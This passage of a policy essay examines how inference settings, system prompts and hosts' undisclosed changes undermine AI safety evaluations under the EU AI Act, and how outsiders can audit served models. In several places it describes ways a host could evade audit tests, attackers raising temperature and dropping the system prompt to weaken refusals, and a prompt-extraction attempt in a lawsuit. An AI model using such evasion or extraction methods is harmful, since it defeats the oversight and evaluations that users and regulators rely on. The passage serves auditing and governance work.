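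Many developers of downloadable models don't have to produce either set of documents. The Act exempts models without systemic risk if they are released under a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and "model usage". So the Act often requires the least for the models that people run in the widest range of engines and settings. Information on model usage could include a recommended template and temperature, but Article 53 doesn't define it.

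These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 53 lets the Commission amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could add inference settings without proposing a new law.

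### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in another adequate way.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) includes a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Each field has boxes showing who should receive the information. The table lists the fields closest to the inference configuration.

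| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | On request | On request | Yes |
| Hash of the released files, or address of the hosted service | On request | On request | No |
| Required hardware and software, with versions | No | No | Yes |
| Inference and evaluation code, if the developer offers it | On request | No | Yes |
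| Hardware used to measure the computation needed for inference | On request | On request | No |

The software field covers what someone needs to use the model, which may differ from what the developer used to test it. A developer who ran the safety tests in Transformers but supports only vLLM could truthfully enter "vLLM 0.13.0". If the model requires no particular software, the developer could enter "N/A". The form has no field for evaluation results, so it has no obvious place for test conditions.

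A footnote about energy shows why regulators might leave inference settings out. Because energy use during inference "depends on more than just the model itself", the footnote limits the field to information that depends only on the model. This makes sense for comparing models' energy use, but applied to safety, the same approach would leave out the settings that can make one checkpoint behave in different ways.

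Downstream providers can ask for additional information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories have to supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The firm behind the shop's assistant could reasonably argue that it needs the temperature and system prompt used in the safety tests. But the firm has to know what to ask for, and the developer can still protect trade secrets.

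### Which system prompt?

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain how the developer intends the model to behave, including by "providing the system prompt". Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

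A model can have several system prompts, and the chapter doesn't specify which one to provide. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that a signatory should provide the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, while its API prompt didn't. An official who saw only one of them could misjudge the risk of political manipulation.

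Chan's reading excludes prompts written by downstream developers, because the signatory can't foresee them. The AI Office would receive the prompt for the signatory's own chat app but not the hardware shop's. This is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office could adopt another. If it did, it might still be able to request the signatory's other prompts under a separate measure, which covers how the model is integrated into AI systems.

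Developers can feasibly publish their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But a list of current prompts doesn't show which one, if any, was used in a safety test. A Model Report could include every prompt a developer uses and still give results from tests run without a system prompt.

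### Test conditions in the safety chapter

Signatories must also describe "how the evaluations were conducted" and how they drew out the model's full capabilities, and compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings. The tests must be rigorous in three respects, and the chapter's glossary suggests ways to show this.

| Requirement | Suggested evidence that could include the configuration |
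|---|---|
| Internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting) | Disclosing "environmental parameters" and repeating tests under different conditions |
| External validity (the result predicts behaviour outside the test) | Documenting how the test environment differs from real use |
| Reproducibility (others can obtain consistent results) | Giving the AI Office the evaluation code and details of the computing environment |

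A full declaration of the inference configuration would help with all three. But the glossary gives these as examples of what a signatory may do, so a developer could choose other evidence. It could describe its test questions, scoring and tools in detail without naming the engine or the temperature, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was enough.

The tests also have to match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The chapter mentions tools, scaffolding, prompt engineering and the amount of computation used in a test, but not sampler settings. For a downloadable model, the rule about misuse should arguably cover sampler settings too, because Huang and colleagues showed that attackers could succeed by changing them and removing the system prompt.

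For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If a sample contains the complete input, an official can see the chat template and system prompt that the developer used. Five samples can easily miss rare failures. If 2% of answers were harmful, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

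Signatories also have to list foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the model is acceptably safe would no longer hold. A developer could use this list to define which configurations its claim covers, for example by writing, "This argument doesn't hold if the key-value cache runs below 16 bits." If a listed condition occurred and materially undermined the argument, the developer would have to update the report. The chapter doesn't require the list to include inference settings, but including them would clarify which changes the developer has to monitor.

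The public receives much less. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards.

### Relying on results from a similar model

A signatory can avoid some duties, including independent external evaluation, if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The glossary counts versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of a model, so this rule could sometimes apply to the same weights in a new configuration. For each risk, the developer has to show that:

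- it doesn't foresee materially different ways for the harm to occur;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The second condition treats lower capability as a sign of lower risk. That is reasonable for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but a poor configuration can also lower a model's score. Suppose an assessed model scores 78% in Transformers. A new model that would score 90% there is tested in Ollama instead and loses 16.6 points, as DeepSeek did on GSM8K. The new model would score about 73% and pass the comparison, even though it is more capable.

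The chapter partly protects against this mistake by requiring developers to run the benchmarks under its evaluation rules and allow a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors. But the similarity conditions don't explicitly require the same inference configuration for both models or set a number for a negligible margin. On a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 7 points.

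The third condition covers refusals more directly, because it lists safety mitigations and the model's "propensities" (behavioural tendencies) among the relevant characteristics. But it refers to known differences, and a developer who has never tested a compressed cache may not know that it weakens refusals. Now that Xu and colleagues have published evidence of large losses in some models, it would be hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

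### California's law for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding and came into force on 1 January 2026. According to Chae and colleagues, it requires developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's Model Report, the protocol is public. But it describes how a company assesses risks in general, which it can do without stating the engine or temperature used for a particular result.

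The law also leaves out most downloadable models. Chae and colleagues note that only a few closed models are known or projected to exceed its computing threshold.

### Reporting formats from researchers

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while at Google. Hugging Face later adopted it as a text file with a machine-readable header. The format made documentation common, but it treats test results as one subject among many. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) also criticises it for taking too long to complete, partly because developers are supposed to list possible users and analyse results for different demographic groups.

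Their alternative, the EvalCard, is a short table of test results. For each test, the developer gives the ability or safety feature measured, the benchmark, the metric and the score. The card separates scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt from those obtained with other prompting methods. It does not record the chat template or system prompt, but a developer can add anything else in a footnote.

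A short format can leave out details that readers need to interpret a score. The sample card for OLMo 2 7B gives a score of 80.6 on a safety benchmark but "N.A" for the metric. Readers can't tell from that row whether 80.6 is a refusal rate or some other measure, or which temperature produced it.

Two other proposals focus on how evaluators work. STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations of advanced models' capabilities, and Audit Cards record an evaluation's context and methods, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The inference configuration would fit in either, since it is part of an evaluation's method.

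Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models that is longer than an EvalCard. It has fields for the model's version, access to tools, the size of the test set, the judge model and the test date. It also has detailed sections on the other models that influenced the training, because they prioritise a model's origins over its benchmark results. One suggested entry for harmful requests is "Refuses 95% of direct requests", but the card has no field for the temperature, engine or system prompt used to get that figure. It covers system prompts only in terms of whether the model leaks them.

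The table compares these two formats with the EU documents.

| Document | Engine | Engine version | Chat template | System prompt | Sampler settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XII | As "relevant software" | Where applicable | Unclear | No | No |
| Model Documentation Form | If required to use the model | Where applicable | No | No | No |
| Safety and Security chapter | Possibly, under test methods | Possibly, under test methods | Possibly, under test methods | Yes | Possibly, under test methods |
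| EvalCard | Optional footnote | Optional footnote | Optional footnote | Optional footnote | Optional footnote |
| Open-weight safety card | No field | No field | No field | No field | No field |

Adding a few fields would fix most of these gaps. Dhar and colleagues want their card to be easy to write, and one line giving the engine, its version, the temperature and a template hash would add little work. The G7's minimum elements for bills of materials would already cover the engine and its version.

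### What counts as a material change?

The EU's rules put most duties on the developer of a model, but users interact with a system that also includes an inference engine, prompts and filters. The opening pages of the safety chapter state that it applies to models and "not AI systems", but they also tell developers to consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available during inference, because these can change how well safeguards work.

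The difficulty is greatest after release. A signatory has to update its Model Report if something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to more tools and a material change in how other systems use the model. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But the glossary doesn't define "material", and the examples don't include an engine update, a new system prompt or a different default temperature.

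Suppose a developer raises the default temperature of its hosted model from 0.5 to 2, a change that raised compliance in the hardware shop example from 1.8% to 26.9%. The developer could call this a material change in the model's behaviour and reassess the model. It could also argue that the weights are the same, that customers could already choose a temperature of 2, and that one borderline question has little to do with systemic risk. The chapter gives no threshold for deciding whether the change is material. If an independent host made the change instead, the developer might never learn of it.

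System prompts fit the rules slightly more easily. The glossary treats versions with different safeguards as distinct, so a developer that removes safety instructions from its prompt has arguably created a new version. But a report that arrives days later can't prevent a short failure like Grok's in July 2025, which lasted 16 hours.

Abraham and Bucknall find the same vagueness in terms such as "substantial modification" and "relevant changes". The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for substantial modification, but it depends on how much computing power is used and mainly concerns fine-tuning. Editing a prompt uses no training computation. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers.

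| What happens | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Capabilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| The developer changes a component, such as a system prompt, safety classifier, routing rule or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

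The last of these would be the most useful for configuration changes because nobody would have to prove an effect on behaviour first. But Abraham and Bucknall's list of components omits the engine's version, the precision of the key-value cache and the sampler defaults. A regulator who adopted the proposal should add them. Otherwise, a host would have to disclose a switch to a coarser cache format only if a test detected the change.

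Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that developers could tune their systems to pass a fixed set of prompts. Their proposal works best for hosted models. Users of downloaded models can change every component themselves, and Abraham and Bucknall leave that case to future work.

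## Can an outsider check which configuration is being served?

Outsiders can often detect that a hosted model has changed, but they usually can't confirm its full inference configuration. A name in a model card or an API response is only the provider's statement about what is running. To prove it, the provider would have to supply evidence that customers could check themselves.

A provider can also be wrong about which configuration it is serving. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If Anthropic had published its intended configuration during those weeks, the description would have been wrong for some requests, even though Anthropic believed it.

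### Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed aren't proof

Different configurations can give the same answer, so a customer can't confirm that the configuration is unchanged by sending the same prompt every day at temperature 0, or with a fixed seed, and comparing the answers. In the hardware shop example, "Sorry" leads by 2 logits, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The host could replace the weights or compress the cache without changing the first token, as long as "Sorry" stayed ahead. A seed fixes only the sampler's random draws. Abraham and Bucknall point out that temperature and seed settings reduce variation within one snapshot but don't guarantee that the provider still runs that snapshot.

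A different answer doesn't prove that the configuration has changed, because rounding can alter the text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared hosts' greedy answers with those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across 100 prompts, the hosts' answers never exactly matched the local ones.

### Hashes and fingerprints

The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash with a test result and call the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other host or developer they studied. Customers can't calculate the hash from the answers they receive, so they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. The hash also can't cover settings that customers send with each request, such as temperature.

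Some APIs return a system fingerprint, a short code for the version or setup that produced an answer. Customers know they should retest when the code changes, but an unchanged code means only that the provider hasn't reported a change.

### Comparing a host with a reference copy

Outsiders can run their own copy of an open model and compare its answers with a host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

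1. Choose 25 prompts. The researchers used short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the host and ten from the reference copy, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens each. This gives 250 answers from each source.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where the tokens match.
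4. Calculate D, the average agreement among the reference answers plus the average agreement among the host's answers, minus twice the average agreement between the two groups.
5. Estimate how large D gets by chance, either from more reference answers or by repeatedly shuffling answers between the groups. If the measured D exceeds 95% of the chance values, conclude that the host's output differs.

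Suppose the shop's model gives one-token answers, and the host secretly uses temperature 2 instead of 1. Two reference answers agree 79.0% of the time, two of the host's answers agree 60.7% of the time, and a reference answer agrees with one of the host's answers 67.6% of the time. D is therefore 0.790 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.676 = 0.045. It would average zero if the temperatures matched.

In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit models from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then used a stricter threshold to test 31 hosted Llama endpoints from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights.

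Perplexity failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The researchers didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause. The host might have compressed the weights or implemented a sampler setting incorrectly. Passing is limited evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, warns against treating a pass as "certifying faithful serving", because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

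A dishonest host could also evade the test. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests and the original model answered the rest. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit copy answered every request. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the original model.

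Newer tests address some of these problems. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare a host's responses with those of a local copy of the model, while avoiding query patterns that the host could recognise. When queries were limited, their test detected changes more reliably than earlier methods. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines services that pass requests on to other providers. It covers changed settings as well as replaced models, and it estimates the share of requests that a substitute model answered.

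Outside tests are more informative when the tester knows the declared sampler settings. Cai and colleagues note that if a host doesn't disclose its temperature, a low benchmark score could come from either a high temperature or a cheaper model.

Developers can also publish test suites for checking hosts. Moonshot AI published one for Kimi K2 in 2025 that compares hosts' tool calls with those from its own service. Such a suite can reveal a faulty template or tool parser, but it would miss a change in refusals unless it included harmful requests. If the prompts are public, a host could also handle them differently from other requests.

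### Watching for changes over time

Outsiders can record a closed model's behaviour and watch for changes, even though they can't run a reference copy. This shows whether the service has changed since the first measurement, but not whether it matched the model card at the start.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model served through an API. The researchers send the letter "x" and request one token of output and the log probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so the researchers average several requests before comparing two periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

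The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They asked some of the companies to explain. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, so outsiders don't know how many of the changes were harmless engine updates. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

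The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. The table shows how the chance of choosing a token changes when an update raises its logit by 0.01, both for a leading token and for one of two tied tokens.

| Before the update | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% to 50.2% | 50% to more than 99.9% |
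| Ahead by 2 logits | 88.1% to 88.2% | Stays at 100% |

To find such prompts, the researchers send many short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keep the inputs whose answers differ. They collect 50 reference answers for each of five prompts. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 requests.

Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method had a 90% chance of giving a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to temperature 0, had a 61% chance at the same cost.

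In a 23-day trial, the cheaper method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. According to Together AI's changelog, one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion weights.

The trial would probably have missed a brief failure, because it checked each endpoint once a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Grok's faulty update in July 2025, for example, was active for 16 hours. A daily check would have had a two-in-three chance of happening during that time, and even then the four-day rule would have excluded the change.

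Neither monitoring method identifies the cause of a change. Both would also miss a new default temperature, because one sets the temperature to 0 and the other uses log probabilities calculated at temperature 1. A customer could check for a new default by sending some requests without specifying a temperature.

### Records signed by the hardware

The strongest evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the host can't secretly alter. The hardware can sign a record of the software and weights loaded in that environment, and customers can compare the hashes in the record with published ones. This is better evidence than a developer's signature on a bill of materials.

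Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in vLLM on an NVIDIA H100 and found that the protected environment reduced output speed by 15.4% with one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests. By comparison, generating a mathematical proof that a model with 13 billion weights produced a particular answer can take several minutes.

The provider has to choose to offer these records, and it has to use open-source software so that outsiders can tell what the hashes represent. Customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Even then, the records cover only what runs inside the protected environment, so they wouldn't include a router or safety filter that runs elsewhere.

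### What outside tests can't see

Outsiders can't read a hidden system prompt through the API. They may notice that an edit to it changed the model's answers, but they can't tell which words the developer changed. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers' API responses showed how the service had routed a request. If a router sends only long conversations to a cheaper model, a monitor that sends just the letter "x" will never reach that model.

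Safety classifiers are hard to monitor for a similar reason. A classifier that acts only on harmful requests may have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so a developer could remove it without triggering an alert. A monitor would have to send harmful requests regularly to notice the change.

Tests through an API also don't establish what a developer's own chatbot runs. The chatbot may use another snapshot, system prompt or classifier.

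### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Testing may also violate the provider's terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that could deter independent tests. Cohere prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

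These clauses may not prohibit every safety test, but a researcher can't be sure how a company will interpret them. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and news reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Hosts can impose similar limits, as Together AI does by prohibiting "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

### Disclosure triggers and a safe harbour

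Abraham and Bucknall propose combining legal protection for testers with their three disclosure triggers, which are changes in capabilities or refusals, drift in answers, and changes to components. Outsiders could test for the first two but would usually depend on the developer to report changes to components. A public log would still help outsiders, because a regulator would have a reason to investigate if a monitor detected a lasting change that had no matching entry.

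The proposed safe harbour would protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Without this protection, a developer required to disclose changes could still prevent outsiders from checking its disclosures.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge several weaknesses. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much change is acceptable. Rotating the test prompts or keeping some private would make it harder, but not impossible, for developers to tune their systems to pass. Developers would also probably resist the extra costs and audits, and the numerical limits would be open to negotiation.

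### Can evaluators inside the company check?

Evaluators with internal access could compare test records with the systems customers use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Such access might let METR confirm which configuration is being served, but the announcement doesn't list that as a task.

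Internal access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other AI developers. It could withhold details of its inference engine or hardware for the same reason.

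In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures during training, evaluation and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. That review could reveal how OpenAI ran its tests, but neither pilot's stated aims include checking whether customers get the tested configuration.

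OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

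An evaluator inside the company could confirm the configuration on a particular day while outside monitors record the service's answers. The monitors could then watch for changes after the evaluator leaves, but they would need to use harmful test prompts to notice a missing safety classifier.

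## How much should be declared?

Outsiders can rarely check a configuration themselves, so they depend on the evaluator's record of it. Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators with more control report in more detail.

| How the evaluator ran the model | What to report |
|---|---|
| On its own machines | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the chat template, optimisations such as prefix caching |
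| Through a provider's API | Provider, exact model identifier, test date, every setting in the request, any revision or fingerprint that the service returns |
| Through a router | Router and version, routing rule, the host and model that answered each request where available, whether retries or fallbacks were on |

Evaluators who run the model themselves should also publish a container or a list of packages with exact versions, where possible. Those who use an API should repeat important tests and treat each result as evidence about the period in which they ran the test. It is fair to ask different things of these two groups, but the evaluators who declare the least will also have the weakest evidence. For example, a router's customer can report every item in the last row and still not know which engine ran the model.

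Pape and colleagues also advise evaluators to fix the configuration before testing, because an honest declaration doesn't prevent cherry-picking. On GPQA, DeepSeek trails Qwen3 4B by 2.5 points in Transformers and leads it by half a point in LMDeploy. A developer who tried both engines could publish the more flattering result and still list every setting correctly.

### Would disclosure help attackers or competitors?

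The system prompt causes the most concern. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) list reasons for keeping it confidential: preventing attacks that manipulate the model through its input, protecting proprietary methods, and stopping users from finding ways around safety rules. They cite Microsoft workshop material that suggests having a model decline to reveal its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent". But the 109 users they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more transparency about system prompts.

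Security researchers have long debated this kind of secrecy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply his reasoning to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-built system's design can slow attackers down, but argue that developers shouldn't rely on it. Attackers may still find a hidden flaw, and outsiders who would have reported it have less chance to look for it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* similarly advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control.

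This is a good answer for system prompts, which users often extract anyway, and for sampler settings, which reveal little. It is less convincing for the exact threshold of a safety classifier or an unpublished set of attack prompts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a reasonable boundary. Developers can publish general information about risks, but should give details of specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. A developer could therefore disclose that a classifier was running but withhold its threshold.

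Competitors are a separate concern. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that a Pathway co-founder had tried to extract its system prompt. One of his messages asked whether an antibiotic belonged to a certain class and then asked for the "pr0mpt". In its complaint, OpenEvidence called system prompts a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset", according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Pathway argued that questioning a public product was lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway, but planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity.

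A company whose product is mostly a prompt around someone else's model does have something to lose by publishing that prompt. It could publish a hash of the prompt and show the text only to a regulator or auditor, as the EU's safety chapter already allows for the most capable models. A plain hash gives little protection to a short or leaked prompt, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. To prevent this, the company can add a long random string to the prompt before hashing and give that string only to the auditor.

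A hash also doesn't show the public what the prompt is for. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* proposes that a company with a confidential prompt should still disclose the prompt's purpose, main restrictions and version history, and whether changes trigger new tests.

Some developers publish the text of their system prompts. Anthropic keeps dated versions, and *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) uses them to compare the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The 5.1 prompt has a long section against reproducing lyrics and other protected works, and new wording on illegal drugs. Outsiders could see both changes, either of which could affect a refusal rate.

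However, the published prompts are incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. xAI also publishes Grok's prompts, but in July 2025 Willison noticed that a line xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts wasn't in the published history. These examples show that a company can publish prompts and stay in business, but also that a test report should include the prompt used in the test.

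### Can the records keep up, and will anyone read them?

A developer can edit a system prompt in seconds. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI removed an instruction about politically incorrect claims from Grok's published prompt on 9 July 2025, added a similar one on 12 July and made further changes on 15 July. The phrase "Grok's published prompt" could therefore refer to any of several texts from that week.

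Keeping up with such changes by hand is a lot of work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that manual forms are burdensome, duplicate the work of writing model cards and have rarely caught on, and proposes collecting the information automatically. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format for this, with one record for each test run. Each record covers who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings and the scores, and can include every prompt and answer. Converters exist for several popular evaluation programs, so evaluators who use those programs don't have to copy the settings by hand.

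Automation can also keep prompt histories current. Willison, an outsider, has software that checks Anthropic's published prompts once a day and summarises any changes, so a developer can maintain such a record too.

A dated record doesn't have to describe the current system if it names the changes that would make it out of date, as *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* recommends.

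Automatic records tend to be long, but the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions and had little time to piece together technical details. Reuel and colleagues therefore offer two views of the same record. If the temperature is missing, the research view lists the missing field, while the summary view shows the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

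*The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* suggests including a field in the record only if deleting it could lead a reasonable reader to a different conclusion. The inference engine's version passes this test because defaults change between versions.

A shorter form won't be enough on its own, though, because even the two most basic settings are usually missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 93.9% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric had no reported temperature, and 95.6% had no reported limit on answer length. Some of these gaps may have arisen when the database copied scores from leaderboards. But for 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6%.

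A detailed declaration can also make a result look more precise than it is. DeepSeek's attack success rate barely varied between seeds within one engine, so someone who saw only those runs could miss the 8.9-point range across engines. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of variation separately. Evaluators who tested only one engine should state that they don't know how much the result would change in another.

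### Record what reached the model

An evaluator who reports only the intended settings may misdescribe the test, because the software running it may not use them. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that could lead to harm, such as leaking passwords or deleting data. It combined 11 models with five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and send it requests. Each model had chosen baseline settings, but only Mini-SWE-agent used them directly. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi built their own requests and sent no temperature, so the server's default applied.

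The table shows the effect on the three models that the researchers ran on their own machines.

| Model | Baseline temperature | Temperature when the harness sent none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6 | 1.0 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the baseline also used a top-p of 0.95, while the server's default was 1. This difference again changed compliance on the hardware shop's question from zero to 11.9%.

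Reasoning settings also varied. Codex requested medium effort for GPT-5.5 but low effort for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code requested high effort, which the researchers' software changed to extra-high for the Qwen models they ran on their machines.

These differences make the safety scores harder to interpret. GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once in four attempts on 28.4% of eligible tasks with Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% with Codex. Mini-SWE-agent used a temperature of 0 and Codex didn't send a temperature, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the other three harnesses didn't send one either and their rates were between 42.7% and 45.5%. Codex's instructions to keep working until the task is finished may have contributed. A reader who saw only the baseline settings would wrongly assume that the temperature was the same for every harness.

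Feng and colleagues could report the difference because they recorded every exchange between the harnesses and the models. They publish the baseline settings and the submitted settings in separate tables, and other evaluators should do the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also used request logs to check three coding harnesses, and its entry for sampler settings is "none sent". This is more useful than a blank because readers then know to look up the server's defaults.

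The server may not apply the settings an evaluator requests. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists a fixed temperature, and the service that passed on the requests didn't report the value it applied. A complete record therefore needs the intended value, the value sent and the value applied for each setting. If the evaluator can't find out the applied value, the record should list it as "unknown".

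### The grader's configuration

The instructions given to a judge model can also change a safety result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate was 13.3% under one set of judge instructions and 37.5% under another. Some sets had the judge assess each claim separately, and some gave it the role of an expert. Rewording the instructions without changing either feature still moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. DeepSeek V3's answers were the same each time, so declaring its full inference configuration wouldn't explain these differences.

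The effect was much smaller for some models; GPT-4.1's rate, for example, varied by only 2.1 points. Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark, varied most, by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Reporting results by category would therefore help readers see how much of a score depends on disputed cases.

Zhang's study shows that naming the judge model isn't enough, though it doesn't show which instructions were right, because Zhang had no human labels to compare with. Zhang advises evaluators to publish the exact instructions too, and suggests that benchmarks report the range of results across several wordings. That range would also discourage readers from treating a single percentage as exact.

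The record should include the judge's own inference configuration, including its version and sampler settings, and explain how unreadable verdicts were handled. Zhang excluded 4.6% of the judgments because they were unreadable, but another evaluator might have counted them as safe.

### A worked declaration

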